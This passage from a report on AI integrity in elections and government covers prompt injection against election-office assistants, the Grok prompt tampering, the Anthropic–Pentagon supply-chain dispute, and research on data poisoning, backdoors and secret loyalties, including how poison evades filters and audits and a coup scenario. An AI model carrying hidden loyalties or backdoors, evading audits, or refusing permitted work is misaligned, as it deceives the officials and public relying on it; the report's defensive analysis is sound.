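Many campaigns use survey answers to build a voter model, which estimates how likely each person on the electoral roll is to support the candidate. If fake respondents claiming to be suburban renters all rejected the candidate, the model would give real suburban renters lower scores, and the campaign might stop visiting them. Each score would still look like a normal estimate, so campaign staff would see no obviously false entry.

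Westwood's experiment shows that an AI respondent can pass as a person, but it does not show how many AI respondents are in real polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) agree that AI could pose challenges for surveys, but argue that Westwood and others overstate the case and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, so they posted it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), by Verasight, which sells surveys, also argues that solutions exist.

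Most people who use AI to fill in surveys probably want the payment and don't care about the result, so their answers would add error without deliberately favouring a candidate. An opponent trying to mislead a campaign would first have to get into its survey. That is fairly easy if the survey uses an open link, harder if it uses an established panel, and very hard if the campaign picks names at random from the electoral roll and contacts those people itself. Random selection costs more, but a campaign could use it for a small survey and compare the results with its online polls. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the online polls, although the two methods often differ somewhat even without fake responses.

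### Advice for small offices and short campaigns

Many election offices have few staff who could set up these defences. In the Brennan Center's survey, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for federal cuts to election security. The share of local officials who wanted government guidance on using AI rose from 31 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2026.

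Most of the Election Assistance Commission's advice concerns what staff type into a chatbot. The commission tells them to keep personal information out of prompts and to use paid workplace accounts. An office could have followed both rules and still been exposed to EchoLeak, because Copilot is a paid workplace tool and it searched the mailbox itself. Voters often email their details to election offices, so the mailbox would have contained personal information that staff never typed into a prompt. The commission's rule that a person must review every output wouldn't have helped either, because the data left as soon as the reply appeared.

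The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber security guidance for democratic institutions* (June 2024) is mostly about deepfakes, impersonation and ordinary hacking. It recommends strong passwords, a second login step and limits on who can open sensitive files. A campaign should do all of this first, because stolen passwords are a proven threat to campaigns. But the guidance, published before AI agents were common, doesn't mention hidden instructions aimed at an organisation's own AI. The Centre also has a separate guide for campaign teams.

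CivAI comes closest to addressing the problem. It explains prompt injection in registration paperwork and advises extreme caution before letting an AI tool access systems and change data. But it doesn't say what that caution should involve, and a county clerk or campaign manager with no security staff would need more specific guidance.

The simplest step is to deny the assistant access to the mailbox that receives messages from the public. A small office can do this in an afternoon, and it removes the easiest route for an attack like EchoLeak, though staff lose automatic summaries of the messages they may most want summarised. The office should also turn off any features it doesn't use for browsing the web, sending messages or editing records. Before buying an agent, it can ask the vendor what the product can do after reading a document from a stranger, and whether the office can see a log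 of every change the agent makes.

Campaigns close within days of the election. After staff leave, the accounts they connected to an AI tool may stay connected for months with nobody monitoring them. Campaigns should assign someone to disconnect those accounts and delete or secure the donor data before the last employee leaves.

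## Changes made by the people who run the AI: Grok, Diella and the Anthropic dispute

An election office can restrict what its AI agent does with a stranger's form, but whoever sets those restrictions can usually also rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its model.

The three cases in this section differ in whether anyone is known to have changed the AI. Someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In Albania, prosecutors accuse officials at the agency behind Diella, an AI "minister", of rigging tenders, but the accusations don't concern the AI's answers. The US government excluded Anthropic's Claude from military systems because of what the company might do to the model, without showing that Anthropic had secretly altered it.

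### Grok's overnight change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the irrelevant answers, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

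In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its internal policies and bypassed its review process. The company did not name the person responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out, or explain how that person got such access. xAI's statement is therefore the only evidence outsiders have that nobody senior approved the change.

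xAI had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The February change is closer to what a careful attacker would want, because an answer that leaves out a few sources looks normal, while a chatbot that brings up South Africa in unrelated conversations is hard to miss. Changes to Grok are also easier to notice because it replies in public, where many people can compare its answers. If an engineer altered a summarising tool used by six planning officers, each officer would see a plausible summary, and hardly anyone else would see one.

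xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automatic systems missed.

The extra checks are probably the most useful of these measures, but only if software enforces them. xAI already had a review process in May, and someone got around it. Publishing the prompts helps only if Grok uses the published text, which readers can't confirm themselves. The monitoring team can shorten an incident, but some people will see the answers before the team responds.

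Stricter review also won't stop a change that the company itself wants. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompts after Grok gave racist responses.

### Diella and the agency that runs it

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Diella would oversee public tenders and assess each bid independently, according to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

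Diella's known role is much smaller. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that it started as a chatbot in January 2025, and that Rama has said it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. An attacker who altered it today could mislead the chatbot's users, but no public evidence shows that this would determine who wins a contract.

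The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and controls it, along with much of the Albanian government's digital infrastructure. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained or imposed restrictions on eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that these two officials were under house arrest and that two men whom prosecutors accuse of leading a criminal group had escaped arrest.

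Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged the agency's tenders in the group's favour and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. bne IntelliNews reports an order to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. A month after the arrests, Koha reported that the director and deputy had not yet been formally charged. Rama responded that "we have to wait and see".

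These allegations concern who won the agency's contracts and are not evidence that anyone changed Diella's instructions, model or data. People can rig a tender without any AI. To show that someone had altered Diella, investigators would need something like a record of the change or saved answers showing that its responses shifted on a particular date.

The case does matter for Diella's planned role. If Diella starts evaluating bids, the agency that controls it will also be buying technology through tenders, and could end up running the system that evaluates bids for its own contracts. Outsiders would struggle to check this. ACQJ's *SPAK also at AKSHI* notes that confidentiality has for years kept the public from seeing all of the agency's contracts and financial data.

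A small change to an AI tool's instructions could decide a tender. Suppose the tool scores two bids at 84 and 82 out of 100, and an insider adds a line telling it to give three extra points for experience with the agency's existing systems. If only the second bidder has that experience, it wins by 85 to 84, and the new rule sounds reasonable. Random sampling of tenders could easily miss this. The agency could publish the scoring instructions before bidding opens. Since a tender may have only five or six bidders, the agency could also have outsiders score every bid again.

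### Why the Pentagon excluded Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

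The government set out its security case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In this view, the department would depend on a black box that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

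Michael pointed to two events. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

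The argument has supporters outside the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government. Lawfare describes a related government concern, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products.

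Anthropic replied that once a model is running on the department's systems, the company has no access to it and can't see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no evidence to rebut this account. By late March it had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

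This second argument is stronger, because cutting off access to the current model does not protect the next one. Its strength depends largely on how good the department's tests are. They compare a new model's answers with earlier results and with human responses, so they should reveal a model that has started refusing ordinary tasks, but they could miss hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The California court noted that the government had not discussed the tests in its record or explained why they would be inadequate.

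The government also cited actual refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal can be dangerous in a military operation, but users would notice it immediately, as they would an outage, whereas they might not notice a secretly altered intelligence summary.

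### Two laws and two rulings

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court. The two courts disagreed largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed for defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
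| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed | Yes, in the court's reading | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law is aimed at hacking and other covert acts, not at a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei the day after the department finalised the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

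The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the second law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that Claude has no back door or kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI.

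Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, the word doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

Anthropic's published limits were not an attack on integrity, but they could still leave the military without a tool it needs. A government may reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier on those terms. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose another vendor. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument in the appeal, saying the government could decline to buy Claude.

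For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, which the government was expected to appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

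### When the government wants the change

Replacing Anthropic doesn't remove the risk that a vendor will tamper with an update, because the new vendor can do the same. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip in unwanted functions.

An incumbent government that can force a vendor to give way creates the opposite danger, because it might use that power to get a tool that favours its own side. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned permitted uses, and neither ruling describes a request for politically slanted answers. But a government could use the same kinds of pressure to demand them. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions. He also said he had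 "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns.

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Unlike Henderson, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the ruling sound alarming.

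Governments can also change tools very quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, publicly announced that its USAi platform would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. An unannounced switch between models could change the answers that thousands of officials receive without anyone in their own offices changing the software.

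Often an agency could change its AI's behavior without the vendor's cooperation. Suppose a welfare ministry runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Three weeks before an election, a minister's adviser has a line added to the system prompt, telling the chatbot to credit the government for each payment and to mention cuts only if someone asks. Every sentence the chatbot writes could still be true, and users would see a polite answer to their question. The ministry's own staff would have made the change through the normal process, so security measures that only keep out outsiders and vendors would not prevent it.

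### Fixed versions and signed instructions

The invented city with the bus depot plan could insist on a fixed version of the AI to stop an engineer at the vendor from adding a line to the system prompt that plays down flooding. The city would test one combination of model, system prompt and settings, record a digital fingerprint of the files, and forbid changes without its consent. Keeping only the model fixed would not help, because the engineer needs to change only the prompt.

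A matching fingerprint proves that the files are the ones the city tested, but not that the tests were any good. A fixed version also gets old, as Katsas pointed out, and the city may miss models that are better at resisting hidden instructions. A sensible compromise would be to allow updates on agreed dates, but never between the start of a consultation and the vote. Before each update, the city could run a saved set of old comments through both versions and compare the reports.

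Digital signatures let software block prompts the city hasn't approved. The person who approves a prompt uses a secret key to compute a code from its exact wording. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If the tool refuses to load a prompt without a valid code, an engineer who gets around the review meeting still can't put the extra line into use.

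We cannot know whether this would have stopped the change to Grok, because xAI has not explained how the person got access. A valid signature proves only that a keyholder approved the words, so an attacker who held the key would have succeeded anyway, as would one who could switch off the software that checks signatures.

Requiring approval from two people reduces that danger. Suppose ten engineers can each change the prompt alone, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). If every change needs approval from two of the ten, an attack requires at least two compromised engineers, which has a chance of about 1.6 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.016).

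These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the engineers go wrong independently. That assumption is false if a manager can order two of them to sign. The city would be better protected if one approver worked for the vendor and the other for the city. For the welfare ministry's chatbot, the second approver would have to be someone the minister can't dismiss, such as an independent auditor.

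### Public change logs

A change log records what changed, when, and who approved it. An insider might rewrite the log, but the city can make this easy to detect by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Altering an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, and anyone who has saved a recent one can see the mismatch. Publishing the log is therefore useful even if hardly anyone reads it, because one journalist or residents' group with a saved copy could detect the change.

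If the log showed that someone had added a line about drainage two days after the consultation closed, an objector could use that as evidence in court. But publishing the full prompt might help outsiders write comments that manipulate the tool. The city could publish only the prompt's fingerprint at first, give the full text to an auditor, and release it to everyone after the vote.

Logs have the same weakness as xAI's published prompts. They prove what people recorded, but an insider could record one prompt and run another.

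### What attestation proves

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software or model ran on a machine, so it can connect the log to the running tool. The invented city could first approve a package containing the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them, and record the package's fingerprint. When the vendor's server loaded a package, a protected part of the hardware would compute that package's fingerprint. The city would then send the server a random number, and the hardware would sign the fingerprint and the number together, using a key that the vendor's staff can't extract.

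The city checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If the engineer has added a line about drainage, the fingerprints won't match. The random number prevents the vendor from sending an old answer recorded before the change. The check depends on the hardware working as its manufacturer promises, so the city has to trust that company too.

Attestation can't show that the approved model is honest. Suppose the developer has trained two models that look the same in ordinary use. Model A summarises every comment fairly, while model B plays down objections whenever a particular property company is the applicant. If the city tested model B only on comments about other companies, it would probably find nothing wrong and approve it. Attestation would then use model B's fingerprint to confirm, correctly, that model B was running, even when it misled the councillors.

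An unaltered model can also produce a misleading report. Attestation would still succeed if the approved tool read a comment containing a hidden instruction, or if someone at the city removed 200 objections before the tool received them. The city would need to save the original comments and have the server sign each report together with fingerprints of the material it had read. That would prove which comments the report was based on, but people would still have to judge whether the report was fair.

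Attestation would protect the public from a slanted prompt in the welfare ministry's chatbot only if someone outside the ministry could check the attestation against a published prompt. If the ministry approved the slanted prompt and then verified its own server, the check would find no mismatch.

### Running the model in-house, or asking a second vendor

An institution can keep a vendor's staff away from a tool by self-hosting, or running the model on computers the institution controls. The Pentagon gets much of the same protection when it uses Claude on its own systems, because Anthropic has no access to the model there. Self-hosting proves little by itself, but it reduces the number of outsiders who could change the tool. New versions still come from the developer and contain whatever it trained into them.

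Self-hosting also gives the institution's own staff more power. Diella already runs under a state agency, so keeping private vendors out would leave the same officials in control. A small council may protect its servers less well than a large company would. If a government wanted a slanted tool, self-hosting might remove the last outsider able to object. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon existed only in its contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used its model.

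A department could, for example, run the same consultation responses through AI tools from several vendors and compare the results. This checks what the tools write but does not show who changed them. Agreement between two tools is only weak reassurance, because both may have learned the same bias from similar training data, or both companies may have given in to pressure from the same government.

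Opposition councillors or a local newspaper could make this comparison if the city published the comments. Outsiders could also test the welfare chatbot by asking it questions every day, as election offices can with commercial chatbots. They could not check a tool that assesses confidential benefit claims, so an auditor with access to the files would have to do it.

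## Backdoors and secret loyalties trained into a model

Attestation can confirm that a ministry is running the model it approved, but not what that model learned in training. A developer, or someone who has tampered with the developer's data, can train a model to behave in ways that would not appear in any system prompt or change log. Researchers have built many such models to study them. There is no public evidence that any government uses a model with a planted political loyalty, though today's tests could easily miss one.

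### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three ways to make a model serve an attacker. An ideological bias, such as a favourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, affects every answer on the subject. A backdoor takes effect only when a trigger appears. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, and a model that has one may adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

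| | Who could install it | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | The developer, or outsiders who publish a lot of slanted text | Ask about the subject many times |
| Backdoor | An insider, or an outsider who plants text where developers collect it | Check the training data, guess the trigger, or inspect the model's internals |
| Secret loyalty | Most plausibly an insider, perhaps working for a state | The same methods, with less chance of success |

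The difference between insiders and outsiders comes from how developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns how to behave from smaller, mostly private sets of examples. An outsider can put text on the web but can't control whether it gets past the developer's filters. An insider can study the filters and add examples to the post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less carefully. They are unsure whether anyone could install a sophisticated loyalty through web pages alone.

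They consider ideological bias the least worrying of the three because evaluators can expose it by asking enough political questions, though they concede that a government's own assessment of neutrality could easily become politicised. Such questioning probably would expose a crude bias, but a mild one is harder to deal with because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

They rate states as the most likely attackers, but also single out executives of AI companies, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

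They cite a 2025 case as evidence that such attacks already happen. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. The case suggests that one outsider can get text into a major model's training data, although the account they cite is partly Pliny's own. The attack also changed the model's answers only for people who wanted forbidden ones.

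### One model in six ministries

A government might license one model for six ministries. The transport ministry uses it to compare bids, the environment ministry to summarise pollution reports, and the labour ministry to sort accident claims. Each ministry writes its own system prompt, so an attacker who tampered with the prompts would have to alter all six. A backdoor in the model, triggered by the name of one construction company, would work in every ministry. It could make the model favour the company's bids, play down its spills and move accident claims from its building sites down the list.

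The backdoor would change very few outputs. If the ministries produce 10,000 summaries each working day and two of them mention the company, the backdoor affects about 500 of the year's 2.5 million summaries, or 0.02 percent. A random check of 299 summaries would have about a 6 percent chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9998²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.06). Each ministry would see fewer than a hundred summaries a year that slightly favor the company, and nobody would be comparing them across ministries.

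If the government discovered the backdoor, it could replace the model fairly quickly, but finding every decision the model had influenced would take much longer, and would be impossible without logs. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point with a fictional coding model that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months. By the time its developer finds out, nobody can tell which code is safe, and companies have to rewrite years of work.

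To limit the damage, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers. Officials could then use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check each other's work. This protects better against a dishonest employee at one company than against planted web pages that all three companies may collect as training data.

### What 250 documents can do

The best evidence on how much planted text a backdoor requires comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly's team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents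 to the training data, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The backdoored models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but it is much simpler than political manipulation. An official who received a page of nonsense would know that the tool had failed. A backdoor that helped a construction company would have to make the model recognise the company in many kinds of document and write a plausible, slightly wrong summary each time. The team also tested a switch from English to German and, in post-training, obedience to harmful requests.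 The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the team did not test anything as complicated as a slanted summary, and they don't know whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison models of any size, which is a reasonable worry, but the experiment didn't test models of every size.

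More complicated behaviour seems to need more training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence praising a politician. Training in a loyalty to the same politician that worked across many different conversations took about 60,000 training conversations. An outsider would find it much harder to get that much material into a model's training data unnoticed, but an insider might not.

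### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained a new copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the question mentioned Michael, but kept to English with other names.

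The researchers offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In simplified form, it is

tendency to use German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the poisoned lists both are always present, so the data settle only that a + b = 1, and training tends to attribute the German to the number task. An ordinary question about Michael has no number task, so its answer depends on b, which has stayed small. The clean lists have the task without Michael and without the tendency to use German. They push a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1.

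This is compatible with Souly's finding that clean training can weaken a backdoor, because Clarke's clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones and the model learned from both together. Unrelated data weakened the effect. The effect also appeared with other data, such as old and current bird names, and in an image classifier. With examples of a model gaming its tests, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but only under the unusual instructions that served as the trigger.

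These models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the effect in a commercial system. But it undermines the obvious safety check of training a test model on a suspicious batch of data by itself. A developer could see nothing wrong in that test, yet adding the same batch to the full collection could create a backdoor.

### DeepSeek's code and the mention of Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike found a possible example of politically triggered behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. In 2025 the company asked the model to write code for 50 tasks, adding irrelevant details about who the code was for. It used 121 versions of these details and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

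Without the extra details in the prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek's answers contained security flaws, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model, Lawfare reports. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent, according to The Hacker News (2025). CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though going from 19 to 27.2 percent is an increase of 43 percent. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

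Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced up to 250 answers, so a rate of 19 percent would normally vary by about 2.5 points (√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.025). The rise is large even for the most striking result among 121 versions. This estimate is rough because the five answers to each task are not fully independent.

It is unclear whether anyone intended the result. VentureBeat describes it as censorship built into the model and accuses DeepSeek of "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. DeepSeek may instead have trained the model only to avoid certain political topics, and that training unintentionally affected its code. A similar side effect occurred in one of the experiments that Clarke and colleagues built on, where a model trained to give outdated bird names adopted the personality of someone from the 19th century. DeepSeek's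 model might also have learned from its training text to associate some of these groups with poorer or less professional software. The Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system, so the fairest comparison would be a prompt about the same system in another region.

It would also be rather clumsy sabotage, since almost a fifth of the model's code was flawed anyway and the attacker would still have to find the software and exploit the flaw. If DeepSeek published its training records, investigators could look for examples that paired these topics with bad code. Without those records, the finding is good evidence of a dangerous bias but weak evidence of a backdoor. Either way, a Tibetan organisation should avoid the model for security work.

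Loyalty-like bias can appear in American models too. Owain Evans, who worked on the Clarke study, found that Claude said the AI investment bubble was less likely to burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, writes that mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. There is no evidence that anyone planted this bias, but an auditor who found it in a government tool would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate, because the answers could look the same either way.

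### Whether a secret loyalty could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about secret loyalties in AI systems. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems replaced most of those people, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need their consent.

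A secret loyalty would let someone gain that control without the public or the army knowing. In the authors' main scenario, the head of an AI company has already replaced many employees with obedient AI systems, and tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation helps design the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces buy robots that run on a descendant of these models. The robots pass the military's tests because the company's technology is far ahead of the testers', and then help the executive take power. The authors argue that the robots would not have to outnumber the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

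The scenario requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote it, as they acknowledge. Banerjee and Aarne also thought that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain them soon. AI has advanced quickly since, so this doubt may not last. The need for deployment is a more lasting obstacle. Even a model that can do excellent research has no military power unless a government puts it in charge of weapons, which the government can refuse to do.

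A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Training a leading model takes people who collect data, write training code, run tests and approve the release. If each person who knew a secret had a 5 percent chance of revealing it in a year, a plot shared by 20 people would have about a 36 percent chance of staying secret for the year (0.95²⁰). With two people, the chance would be about 90 percent (0.95²). The 5 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why Forethought worries about companies that replace staff with AI. This may already be happening in programming. Banerjee and Aarne mention that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that AI had written all of his code in December 2025.

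Relying on AI workers could also expose a plot to insert a secret loyalty, because these systems leave records of their instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI workers to refuse any request to insert one. They also recommend security that holds even against senior executives, which is difficult to arrange inside a company because executives usually appoint the people responsible for security.

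An attacker would also have to avoid discovery for years. Testers could examine saved copies of the model with methods that did not exist when the attacker trained it, and one convincing discovery could destroy the company. But Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 experiment in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

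A coup is therefore a serious but remote danger at present. A loyalty that only favoured one party in summaries, bids and letters would require much less, because it would need no robots and the six ministries would already have given the model access to that work.

### Checking the training data

A developer has the best chance of catching a secret loyalty before training, while the examples that would teach it are still readable. Lamerton and Roger tested this on their own data. They had built models that encouraged users with extreme views to commit political violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician. The models almost always behaved normally when the act would benefit a different politician or the user didn't hold extreme views.

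The researchers then had another AI model, the monitor, rate 100 random conversations from each training file by how concerning they were. In the most diluted file, where about 3 percent of the conversations were poisoned, the monitor gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. That false alarm rate is tolerable, because a person can read three conversations in a few minutes.

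The same method would work poorly against Souly's 250 documents. The developer of the 13-billion-parameter model would have to check about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 250 (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000016)). AI could read that many, but finding one would still leave the other 249 in the training data.

Filters that check every document are better, but they have to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation and conclude that the planted text would still be a tiny part of a large training set. The Pravda network published millions of articles in 2024, so a determined organisation could publish 250,000.

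Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence. Subtler data can evade a monitor. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

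Removing suspicious examples doesn't always remove the behaviour either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted habits in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and some of these habits came from the model that wrote the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, while dropping the prompts from the training data did not.

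Developers should record where each training example came from and which model wrote it, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. If investigators later found that one model had a secret loyalty, they could trace every other model that had learned from its answers. The records need the same protection as a change log.

### Questioning the model

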